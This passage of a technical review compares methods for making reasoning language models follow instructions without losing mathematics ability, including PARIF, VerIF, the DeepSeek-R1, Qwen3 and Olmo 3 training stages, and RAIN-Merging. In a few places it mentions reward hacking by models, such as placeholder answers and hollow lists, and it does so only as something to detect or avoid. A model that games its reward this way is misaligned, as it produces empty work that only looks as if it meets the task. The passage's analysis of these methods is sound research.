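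The dynamic weights can't favor harder constraints by much. A constraint that no answer satisfies has the highest weight but earns nothing, so the weights that affect the reward lie between 0.70 and 0.98. If all 16 answers satisfy a constraint, it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer of equal quality, and GRPO subtracts that amount as part of the mean. Mu and colleagues did not test dynamic weights against equal ones.

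The quality score, which they call the *correctness proxy*, has two parts:

$$\text{Cor}(y) = I_F(y)\cdot I_C(y), \qquad r(y) = \text{Cor}(y)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\text{Check}(y,c_i),$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints. A judging model, Qwen3-32B, first compares the answer with a list of eight signs of reward hacking, such as unfilled placeholders, hollow lists and meaningless repetition. If it finds one, $I_F$ is 0 and the answer earns nothing. Otherwise $I_F$ is 1, and the judge rates from 0 to 1 how well the answer addresses the original question, which gives $I_C$. It reads the question without the constraints, so that it doesn't start following them itself.

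IFDecorator's intent check only passes or fails an answer, whereas PARIF gives half the reward to an answer that satisfies every constraint but only half addresses the question. Unlike Guo and colleagues, Mu and colleagues do not report a hack rate, so the evidence that the proxy works is indirect. The judge may also mistake a legitimate answer for hacking, because it isn't given the constraints. One sign of hacking on its list is a thin answer wrapped entirely in quotation marks, which a user might have asked for.

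### Mathematics problems with a constraint attached

Stage II uses 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 everyday questions. Each everyday question has at least one constraint that needs a judge. Each mathematics problem has exactly one constraint, such as including a closing phrase, answering in Spanish, or using digits instead of number words. Mu and colleagues left out length limits, which they considered unsuitable for mathematics.

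The reward is now all-or-nothing with respect to the constraints:

$$r(x,y) = \text{Cor}(x,y)\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{m}\text{Check}(y,c_i).$$

For a mathematics problem, Cor is 1 if the result matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. A solution earns 1 only if it is correct and includes the required closing phrase. Otherwise it earns 0, so the model can no longer gain by sacrificing one requirement to meet the other.

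This strictness can penalize sound mathematics. If some answers in a group succeed fully, GRPO treats a correct solution that lacks the closing phrase like a wrong one and makes the whole output less probable, including the reasoning trace.

### Separate rewards for trace and answer

To discourage answers that contradict their own traces, Mu and colleagues score how well the answer fits the trace. After the model has written its output, they run the text through the model again and average the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the answer. With $p_i$ as the probability of the $i$-th answer token and $|y|$ as the answer's length, the *consistency score* is

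$$\text{Cons}(o) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} p_i.$$

The answer's tokens receive the reward $r$, and the trace's tokens receive $r \cdot \text{Cons}(o)$. GRPO then computes advantages for the two parts separately. In this example, two of four outputs succeed:

| Output | Reward | Consistency | Reward for trace | Advantage of trace | Advantage of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
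| B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| D | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

Both successful answers are reinforced equally, but A's trace gains more than B's because it made the answer easier to predict.

To test whether the score measures consistency, Mu and colleagues drew 64 responses to each problem and swapped the answers between traces. Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.75 on AIME 2025 and from 0.91 to 0.80 on IFBench. The answer therefore depends on its trace, but a mismatched answer still scores quite high, presumably because many of its tokens are predictable without the matching trace.

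Because the consistency score averages over the whole answer, it barely changes when the answer breaks an exact-form constraint once. Suppose a 400-token answer contains one forbidden comma whose token probability is 0.05, where a permitted token would have had 0.95. The comma lowers the score by only 0.9/400, or about 0.002, although the program that looks for commas will catch it.

The formula has another odd effect when all the outputs in a group succeed. The answers then have zero advantage, but the traces still differ in consistency, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90 become advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. On prompts the model has mastered, training therefore rewards the traces for consistency alone. Mu and colleagues argue that the outcome reward stops the model from inflating the consistency score, but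 that argument doesn't apply here. They also include an entropy bonus for the trace and a penalty for drifting from the stage I model, which should limit the effect.

Answers may also become more consistent with their reasoning traces without a reward for consistency. Ren and colleagues rewarded only constraints and correct answers, but R1-Qwen-7B's consistency on IFEval, as rated by GPT-4.1, still rose from 56.9 to 63.9. Most traces mention the constraints, so answers that follow them more often will also match the traces more often.

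### The trade-off across the two stages

Qwen3-8B's average across 13 scores from six instruction benchmarks rose from 70.71% to 73.01% after stage I and to 74.58% after stage II. Its hard accuracy on IFEval rose from 83.73% to 88.85% and then to 89.78%. The table lists other adherence scores alongside accuracy on mathematics and programming, all in per cent. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

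| Training of Qwen3-8B | FollowBench, soft accuracy | IFBench, hard accuracy | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.22 | 31.01 | 74.32 | 51.38 |
| Stage I | 67.11 | 35.03 | 68.43 | 55.78 |
| Stages I and II | 69.16 | 39.12 | 74.50 | 56.81 |
| Stages I and II, outcome reward alone | 67.87 | 40.48 | 71.25 | 54.76 |
| Stage II only | 64.98 | 33.33 | 75.63 | 53.61 |

Stage I lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 5.89 points. The model learned nothing about mathematics in this stage, and its responses became shorter as training went on. Shorter responses suit factual questions with formatting rules better than contest problems. Programming still improved, and Mu and colleagues suggest that code needs both reasoning and strict attention to syntax.

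After stage II, the AIME 2024 score was back at its starting level and adherence was higher than before. The AIME 2025 score fell from 67.29% to 60.10%, then recovered to 65.13%, still 2.16 points below its starting level.

Training on the new data with outcome reward alone recovered 2.82 of the 5.89 points lost on AIME 2024, and adding the consistency score recovered another 3.25. With the consistency score, adherence improved on FollowBench but was four prompts worse on IFBench.

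The 3.25-point difference is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each attempted 16 times, and the comparison rests on one training run of each kind. When Mu and colleagues repeated the training with other judging models, the AIME 2024 scores were 72.50% and 73.33%, even though the judge does not score mathematics problems. Differences of a point or two therefore seem normal between runs. The overall benefit of the consistency score is also smaller than it appears in the paper. The paper lists the outcome-only version's average over these four tests as 56.36%, but its four scores average 58.59%, so the gap to the full method is 1.3 points, not 3.6.

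The version trained without stage I had the best AIME 2024 score, but its adherence hardly improved. This suggests that the model benefits from practising constraints before it faces an all-or-nothing reward. However, that version also trained on 16,000 fewer prompts, so the amount of practice may matter more than the order of the stages.

Stage I also changed the reasoning traces. A judging model decided whether each constraint had shaped the reasoning or the trace had only restated it. On IFEval, the share of traces that passed rose from 73.53% to 86.64% for R1-Qwen-7B and from 87.78% to 92.78% for Qwen3-8B. If these judgements are right, the lazy reasoning that Wang and colleagues call prevalent affected only about one in eight of Qwen3-8B's traces before this training.

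Imitating a stronger model reduced accuracy far more. Mu and colleagues had the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model answer the same prompts and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its responses. IFBench rose to 37.07%, close to PARIF's score, but AIME 2024 fell from 74.32% to 53.96%.

### Five methods on the same models

Earlier results for RAIF, VerIF, IFDecorator and Light-IF came from different models and tests. Mu and colleagues tested all four on the same benchmarks as PARIF and measured Light-IF's accuracy, which its developers had not reported. RAIF filters out reasoning that doesn't raise the reward, VerIF combines code checks with a judge, and Light-IF trains the model to plan for constraints and check them.

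In the table, "Adherence" is the average of the 13 instruction scores. "General" is the average of WritingBench and the five tests to the left of the "General" column. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Adherence | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 48.09 | 93.20 | 54.38 | 37.92 | 48.24 | 27.34 | 52.23 |
| with RAIF | 53.29 | 93.20 | 56.25 | 39.38 | 54.90 | 31.33 | 56.58 |
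| with VerIF | 57.81 | 93.60 | 55.60 | 40.42 | 46.72 | 29.33 | 53.41 |
| with PARIF | 58.31 | 94.60 | 53.96 | 41.67 | 51.26 | 32.06 | 55.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.71 | 96.80 | 74.32 | 67.29 | 73.15 | 51.38 | 72.99 |
| with IFDecorator | 70.86 | 97.20 | 74.17 | 65.00 | 74.47 | 54.87 | 73.84 |
| with Light-IF | 73.63 | 95.40 | 68.50 | 63.75 | 73.73 | 51.69 | 70.18 |
| with PARIF | 74.58 | 97.20 | 74.50 | 65.13 | 73.20 | 56.81 | 74.14 |

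On R1-Qwen-7B, PARIF and VerIF are nearly tied in adherence. VerIF scores higher on IFEval, with 71.93% against 70.70%, and PARIF leads by two prompts on IFBench. RAIF improved adherence about half as much but has the best general average. Much of its lead over PARIF comes from WritingBench, without which RAIF averages 55.0% and PARIF 54.7%.

None of the three methods lowered R1-Qwen-7B's average score on the three mathematics tests. This includes VerIF, whose reward used no mathematics problems, so constraint training does not always make a model worse at mathematics.

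Light-IF raised Qwen3-8B's adherence by 2.92 points, but the model's average on the three mathematics tests fell by 3.6 and its WritingBench score dropped from 7.50 to 6.80 out of 10. Wang and colleagues report no results for models with 8 billion parameters, the size of this Light-IF model. PARIF raised adherence by 3.87 points and lowered the mathematics average by about 0.5. IFDecorator lowered that average by about 0.7 and barely improved adherence.

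### How much weight the comparison can bear

Mu and colleagues describe their result as pushing out the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on both adherence and reasoning. To test this, they redrew their selection of benchmarks at random 1,000 times, and PARIF stayed on the frontier every time. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one benchmark, but because every redraw used the same scores, it doesn't show whether a second training run would reproduce them.

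The abstract also reports relative gains, which look larger than the changes in points. The 21.25% gain for R1-Qwen-7B is 10.22 points, and the 5.47% gain for Qwen3-8B is 3.87 points. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, improved by eight points on IFBench but by at most one point on each of the three scores for the Chinese-language CFBench.

Some of the measurements differ between research groups. Peng and colleagues found that VerIF raised R1-Qwen-7B's IFEval score by 15.7 points, while Mu and colleagues found a gain of 13.9 points. The two groups also disagree about whether VerIF slightly raised or slightly lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score.

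The discrepancy is much larger for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Mu and colleagues list at 33.09% on IFEval, while Peng and colleagues and Ren and colleagues each measured 71.5%. If 71.5% is correct, the PARIF version of R1-Qwen-7B would not beat this ordinary instruction-tuned model on IFEval, let alone double its score. This possible error doesn't affect the ranking of the five methods, but it is a reason for someone who didn't develop any of them to repeat the comparison.

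The evidence is also limited by model size. PARIF's results cover three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, average adherence rose by only 2.31 points. The self-supervised method raised the FollowBench score of a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation by 6.4 points, but Ren and colleagues report no mathematics or science scores for that model.

PARIF's stage II rewards a correct answer in the required form, but neither group tested for that combination. Their mathematics tests had no constraints, and their instruction benchmarks did not include contest problems. Running Qwen3-8B on MathIF before and after PARIF would show whether the model now answers correctly and follows the constraints on the same problem.

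## Later training stages in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

PARIF trained a finished 8-billion-parameter model on constraints and mathematics. Developers of large reasoning models face the same trade-off between adherence and reasoning earlier, when they decide what to train on after the model has learned to reason. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Allen Institute for AI have each published adherence and reasoning scores for successive *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Adherence rose considerably in the later stages for all three models. Mathematics and programming scores fell by two to three points over those stages in Qwen3-32B but mostly rose in the other two models.

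### From R1-Zero to R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, directly with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and use of the reasoning markers. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its traces mixed English and Chinese, and it satisfied every constraint on fewer than half of IFEval's prompts.

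The second model, R1, went through four stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned on *cold-start* data, a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, to produce a checkpoint named Dev1. It then produced Dev2 through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language.

The third stage used *rejection sampling*, in which a model writes many answers and only the good ones become training examples. DeepSeek added examples of writing and other tasks that need no long reasoning. Some of the added examples came from the fine-tuning data of its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Fine-tuning on this mixture produced Dev3, and a last round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests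 produced R1.

The table gives the scores in per cent. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad.

| Checkpoint | Latest training | IFEval, hard accuracy | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 46.6 | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start data | 71.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
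| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on mixed data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed data | 83.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 |

R1's IFEval score is 36.7 points higher than R1-Zero's, and 25.1 of those points were already present at Dev1. The two mixed stages added 11.3. The reinforcement learning on reasoning between Dev1 and Dev2 raised AIME by 15 points and changed IFEval by 0.3, or about two prompts. Improving a model's reasoning therefore doesn't always reduce its instruction adherence, even when the rewards are mostly for correct answers.

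Dev1 scored 18.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start dataset. But Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero, which had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Dev1 had only imitated a few thousand examples. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, so the cold-start data probably improved mathematics a great deal.

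Reinforcement learning on reasoning recovered 15.0 of the 18.9 points by which the model trailed R1-Zero on AIME, and the mixed stages recovered the rest. But R1 still finished 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below it on GPQA, a set of science questions.

The final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek included general requests only in the last 400 because longer training against a preference model risked reward hacking. The reward combined correctness on reasoning problems, scores from helpfulness and safety reward models, and terms for format and language. It had no separate term for constraints such as word limits. The IFEval score still rose by 5.2 points, perhaps because the helpfulness model also gives lower scores to answers that ignore an instruction.

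DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same base model and offers a rough baseline for the share restored. It scored 86.1% on IFEval, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), so

$$\frac{83.3 - 46.6}{86.1 - 46.6} = \frac{36.7}{39.5} \approx 93\%.$$

Reading this figure as a repair of lost adherence overstates the effect of the later stages. R1-Zero had never been trained to follow instructions, so much of its gap to DeepSeek-V3 was adherence it had not yet learned.

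### Qwen3-32B

Qwen3-32B also went through four stages. The first two taught it to reason, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the third, called *thinking mode fusion*, the Qwen team fine-tuned the model so that users could turn off its reasoning. The fourth, *general reinforcement learning*, covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, tool use and open-ended requests. Programs scored some outputs, as in IF-RLVR, and models scored others.

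The Qwen team tested the model after the second, third and fourth stages. The first three columns below show scores with reasoning on, and the last shows the finished model's scores with reasoning off. Multi-IF tests instruction following in eight languages. LengthCtrl, an in-house test, measures how close creative writing comes to a requested length.

| Test | After reasoning stage | After fusion | After general stage | Finished model, direct |
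|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, hard accuracy | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |

The last two stages together raised IFEval by 12.0 points but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. Most of the AIME drop occurred during fusion, and slightly more than half of the LiveCodeBench drop occurred during general reinforcement learning.

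The Qwen team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems. The team deliberately accepted this loss for a more versatile model. The trade seems reasonable for a general assistant, since 2.4 points on AIME is less than one of its 30 problems. For contest mathematics alone, the checkpoint from before fusion would have been slightly better.

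R1 improved slightly on both kinds of problem in its final stage. DeepSeek kept rewarding correct answers to reasoning problems throughout, whereas the five abilities that the Qwen team lists as targets of its general stage don't include mathematics or programming. This difference could explain why only Qwen3-32B lost accuracy, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Fusion improved the model's adherence with reasoning on, by 5.4 points on IFEval and 8.0 on LengthCtrl. This is surprising because the instruction-following examples used in fine-tuning had no reasoning traces. The examples with traces covered the same subjects as the first stage, which were mathematics, code, logic and science. The model apparently applied what it learned about instructions from direct answers to answers that follow a long trace.

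Length limits remained a weak point. With the finished model's direct score as the baseline, the last two stages restored

$$\frac{73.5 - 62.6}{87.3 - 62.6} = \frac{10.9}{24.7} \approx 44\%$$

of the LengthCtrl score that reasoning cost. After general reinforcement learning, the gap between the two modes was still 13.8 points, compared with 14.3 after fusion. That stage improved length control in both modes by similar amounts and did little about the specific harm from reasoning.

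On IFEval, the same calculation gives 118%, because the finished model scored higher with reasoning than without it. Senthil Kumar found that the same model scored lower with reasoning, but those scores were 7 to 11 points below the Qwen team's, so the two sets of tests must have used different settings. It is therefore uncertain whether any loss on IFEval remained after general reinforcement learning.

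These results also provide little evidence about how the smaller Qwen3 models, such as Qwen3-8B, learned to follow instructions, because those models skipped the four stages and were trained on the outputs and token probabilities of larger Qwen3 models.

### Olmo 3 Think

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a fuller account of training. The institute fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.3 million examples, then applied DPO to pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the better answer and Qwen3-0.6B the worse one.

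The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. These included 30,186 mathematics problems and 30,186 prompts with constraints, along with programming tasks and general chat. The constrained prompts came from IF-RLVR, and an answer to one earned a reward only if it satisfied every constraint. After releasing the model, Ettinger and colleagues continued the same run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

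| Olmo 3 Think 32B | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 83.9 | 37.0 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| After DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 81.9 | 78.6 |
| After 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 74.2 |
| After 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 69.1 |

DPO improved mathematics and programming but lowered adherence by 3.3 points on IFEval and 2.6 on IFBench. The 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. At both sizes, reinforcement learning then raised adherence well above its level before DPO.

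The two reinforcement learning rows make the cleanest comparison in any of these tables because they share the same data and method and differ only in the amount of training. The extra 1,550 steps added 4.8 points on IFEval, 20.5 on IFBench, 3.8 on AIME 2024 and 5.6 on AIME 2025, and left LiveCodeBench almost unchanged. Instruction adherence and mathematics can evidently improve together when the model trains on both.

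General answer quality did decline, with AlpacaEval falling by 5.1 points over the same steps and losing what remained of its gain from DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a larger drop on this test when they trained Tülu 3 on constraints alone.

The smaller model also did less well in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 12.3 points higher on IFEval and 1.9 points higher on AIME 2025, but 3.0 points lower on AIME 2024.

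### Several changes at once

Scores from successive checkpoints show when an ability changed, but each stage altered several things. Qwen3's fusion stage introduced direct answers, instruction-following examples, translation, role-playing and a switch between modes. Any of these could have raised the IFEval score or lowered the AIME score. To isolate the effect of the instruction-following examples, the Qwen team would have to train a second copy of the model through the same stage without them. Neither DeepSeek's stage table nor Qwen's includes results for such a copy.

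A small experiment by Ettinger and colleagues comes close. While choosing the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, they trained one copy of an older Olmo model on 100,000 reasoning examples, and other copies on the same examples plus up to 100,000 of one other kind. Adding instruction-following examples raised the IFEval score from 35.7% to 70.4% and barely changed the MATH score, which went from 74.6% to 74.5%. However, a Python programming score fell from 35.4% to 25.0%.

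This is good evidence that instruction data can greatly improve adherence without harming mathematics. The drop in programming score is harder to interpret, because chat, safety and multilingual examples also lowered that score, though by less. The copies with added data also trained on more examples, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of replacing some of the reasoning data with instruction data.

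They also tested whether DPO's harm to adherence lasts. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter model, they ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with and without DPO beforehand:

| Training of Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFEval | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.9 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 75.9 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
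| Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

After reinforcement learning, the two versions were nearly equal in adherence, and the one with DPO was still about three points better at mathematics and programming. The 0.5-point gap on IFEval means little, because Ettinger and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of the same model differ by a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on IFEval and 0.5 on AIME 2024. Those figures don't include variation between training runs, and each score here comes from a single evaluation.

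### Missing measurements

Even a detailed report may not measure both reasoning and instruction following right after the stage that trains instruction following. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon model with 106 billion parameters and eight training stages, one of which is reinforcement learning on instruction following. That stage raised IFEval from 90.5% to 94.5% and IFBench from 63.8% to 77.8%. They had last tested the model on AIME two stages earlier, after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and did not test it on AIME again until the end of training.

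After four more stages, the model scored 88.3% on AIME 2025, up from 88.0% at the previous measurement, and 86.7% on AIME 2026, down from 87.4%. The instruction-following stage may have temporarily reduced math performance, but these scores show no lasting loss.

The same model's results are also a reason to doubt the Qwen team's conjecture. Its AIME 2025 score fell by 2.8 points and its AIME 2026 score by 2.6 during the stage that trained reasoning. Those drops are slightly larger than Qwen3-32B's, and training on a broader range of tasks can't have caused them. Small declines on AIME may be common between stages, although Qwen3-32B's LiveCodeBench score also fell at both steps.

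Chang and colleagues warn that a later stage can undo the gains of an earlier one because every stage changes the same parameters. This happened in an NVIDIA model when instruction training followed preference training. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), using only constraint checkers for the reward lowered the model's scores on tests of human preference. For another model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers trained on most of the checkable tasks together, partly to prevent such losses.

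An English-only instruction benchmark can also miss problems in other languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares one model's IFEval scores in English and Hindi before and after its reinforcement learning stage. The strict instruction-level score rose from 73.26% to 87.17% in English but fell slightly in Hindi, from 60.51% to 59.64%. Qwen3-32B's 11.6-point gain on Multi-IF, which includes Hindi, suggests that later training can improve adherence in several languages. DeepSeek's stage table has no comparable multilingual test, so it is unknown whether R1's gain extends beyond English.

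## Merging a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one

DeepSeek and the Qwen team improved adherence by training their reasoning models further. Often, though, someone has already trained another model from the same base to follow instructions. *Merging* adds numbers to the reasoning model's weights to transfer part of what the instruction-tuned model learned, with no further training. In the most careful version so far, merging closed about half of the IFEval gap between a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and its instruction-tuned counterpart, with no visible loss in mathematics. On three newer instruction benchmarks, it closed only a sixth to a third of the gap.

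### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the *task vector*, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. Let $\theta_B$ be the weights of the base model, $\theta_I$ those of the instruction-tuned model and $\theta_R$ those of the reasoning model. The instruction vector and the merged model are then

$$\tau = \theta_I - \theta_B, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_R + \lambda\tau,$$

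where $\lambda$ sets how much of the vector to add. The models must have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

Suppose a model has only three weights. The base is (1.0, 2.0, 3.0), the reasoning model (1.4, 2.0, 2.9) and the instruction-tuned model (1.0, 2.5, 3.1). The instruction vector is (0, 0.5, 0.1), and adding all of it to the reasoning model gives (1.4, 2.5, 3.0). The first weight keeps its change from reasoning training, and the second gains the change from instruction tuning. The third returns to its base value because the two kinds of training changed it by equal amounts in opposite directions.

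In real models, the two sets of changes may interfere less than this. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared the main directions of change in reasoning and instruction vectors from the Qwen2.5 family. The similarity was almost always below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But random directions in spaces this large are also nearly perpendicular, so the result is only weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

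In an early success, merging improved adherence to one constraint, the language of the answer. Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, found that the 70-billion-parameter R1 distillation answered only 19.0% of Thai prompts in acceptable Thai. They briefly fine-tuned a Thai instruction model on reasoning examples and merged it with the R1 distillation, giving the Thai model more weight in the later layers. The merged model answered 87.6% of the prompts in acceptable Thai, compared with 98.8% for the original Thai model.

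The merge transferred Thai ability better than general instruction adherence. On the English IFEval, the merged model scored 82.9%, below the R1 distillation's 85.7%. It solved five fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than the distillation in English, but the same number in Thai.

### When merging breaks the format

An instruction-tuned model answers without writing a reasoning trace first, so its task vector does not help a model close one. Adding that vector to a reasoning model can make the model less likely to write the marker that ends its trace. Without the marker, a checker may count the whole trace as part of the answer.

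Huang and colleagues found that after a plain merge of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.4% of the responses to IFEval prompts had no closing marker. That is about 35 prompts. The plain merge scored only 15 prompts below their own method, so missing markers could explain the whole difference on this test.

Some pairs of models merge without such trouble. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) blended direct-answer and reasoning versions of Qwen3 and found no collapse at any ratio. Some blends beat the reasoning version on accuracy while using fewer tokens. The Thai merge also kept the trace format in every response, probably because the Thai model had already been trained to write traces.

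### How RAIN-Merging protects the markers

RAIN-Merging first removes the part of the instruction vector that would affect the markers. Huang and colleagues ran the reasoning model on 150 traces from mathematics, programming and science, and recorded the input to each module (an attention or feed-forward component of a layer) at the marker positions.

A module multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix of weights. If merging adds $\Delta$ to that matrix, the module's output changes by $\Delta h$. The aim is to keep as much of $\Delta$ as possible while making $\Delta h$ zero at every marker. With the recorded inputs as the columns of a matrix $H$, the solution is

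$$\Delta^{\perp} = \Delta\,(I - HH^{+}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $H$. The changes that leave all the recorded outputs alone make up the *null space*, and the formula projects $\Delta$ onto it.

For example, suppose a module has two weights, the input at the marker is (1, 1), and the merge would change the weights by (0.5, 0.1). This change would raise the output at the marker by 0.6. Projection turns it into (0.2, −0.2), which has no effect at the marker because 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The merge still affects ordinary text, but less: for another token with input (1, 0), the output rises by 0.2 instead of 0.5.

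The protection is approximate, because changes at other tokens can affect the marker through attention. It was enough in practice, as every response to the IFEval prompts had a closing marker after the full method.

### How it decides what to keep

The second stage scales each module according to how its attention heads respond to instructions. Its measure of that response resembles the constraint-attention measure of Li and colleagues, but this stage uses the measure to change the model.

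Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer IFEval prompts and kept 365 answers that satisfied every constraint. A language model then marked the instruction in each prompt and the parts of the answer that it governed. For each attention head, let $a$ be the average attention that the governed parts pay to the instruction, and $u$ the average attention that the rest of the answer pays to it. The head's share of the projected vector is

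$$\alpha = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{a - 10u}{1+u},\ 0,\ 1\right).$$

With illustrative values of $a = 0.6$ and $u = 0.02$, a head receives 39% of its change. A head with the same $u$ but an $a$ of 0.1 receives none. Feed-forward modules, which have no heads, use the average for their layer. The formula comes from an approximation that needs no gradients, so the procedure requires only running the model and doing arithmetic on its weights.

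Since $\alpha$ never exceeds 1, this stage can only shrink parts of the vector. Some of its benefit might come from adding a smaller vector. Shrinking the whole vector uniformly by the same overall amount would test this.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

The table gives percentage scores for the two original models and four ways of improving the reasoning model. "Fine-tuned" means supervised fine-tuning on the 365 calibration answers. AIM-TIES, the strongest of the other merging methods, weights changes by their effect on the model's activations and drops small or conflicting ones. CELLO and InfoBench test complex instructions, Aider tests code editing, and Arena-Hard uses a judging model to compare open-ended answers. The mathematics score averages six tests, bringing the total number of reasoning and general tests to nine.

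| Test | Instruct | Reasoning | Fine-tuned | Plain merge | AIM-TIES | RAIN-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, hard accuracy | 70.43 | 55.45 | 62.48 | 60.44 | 62.78 | 63.22 |
| CELLO | 19.15 | 16.59 | 17.11 | 16.97 | 17.93 | 19.03 |
| InfoBench | 78.49 | 71.73 | 68.58 | 73.07 | 73.11 | 74.53 |
| ComplexBench | 43.63 | 32.72 | 32.15 | 33.34 | 34.28 | 35.66 |
| **Instruction average** | 52.92 | 44.12 | 45.08 | 45.96 | 47.02 | 48.11 |
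| Mathematics | 47.27 | 64.75 | 62.57 | 64.22 | 65.92 | 68.75 |
| GPQA | 29.80 | 44.44 | 41.92 | 42.93 | 49.49 | 54.55 |
| Aider | 33.33 | 29.63 | 28.89 | 26.67 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Arena-Hard | 62.86 | 65.29 | 64.67 | 64.53 | 63.64 | 65.73 |
| **General average** | 43.32 | 51.03 | 49.51 | 49.59 | 53.10 | 55.59 |
| Minutes to produce | – | – | 120 | 1 | 19 | 21 |

With the instruction-tuned model as the baseline, RAIN-Merging restored

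$$\frac{63.22 - 55.45}{70.43 - 55.45} = \frac{7.77}{14.98} \approx 52\%$$

of the IFEval gap. Fine-tuning restored 47% and the plain merge 33%. On the average of the four instruction tests, RAIN-Merging restored 45%.

The fine-tuning baseline is weak. It made 20 passes over only 365 examples, which probably explains why it raised the model's IFEval score but lowered its InfoBench score. VerIF's reinforcement learning raised the same model's IFEval score twice as much as RAIN-Merging did.

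Huang and colleagues calibrated on IFEval prompts and then tested on IFEval, but this overlap seems to have made little difference to the IFEval score, which was 62.92% when they calibrated on 260 InfoBench instructions instead. The general average fell to 52.59% with that change, so the gains in reasoning depend on the calibration examples.

Gains were smaller on three benchmarks not used for calibration. The IFBench score rose from 17.69% to 19.39%, a gain of about five prompts that closed 17% of the gap to the instruction-tuned model. The method closed 33% of the gap on XIFBench, which covers six languages, and 25% on EIFBench, which combines many tasks and constraints.

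### Did reasoning improve?

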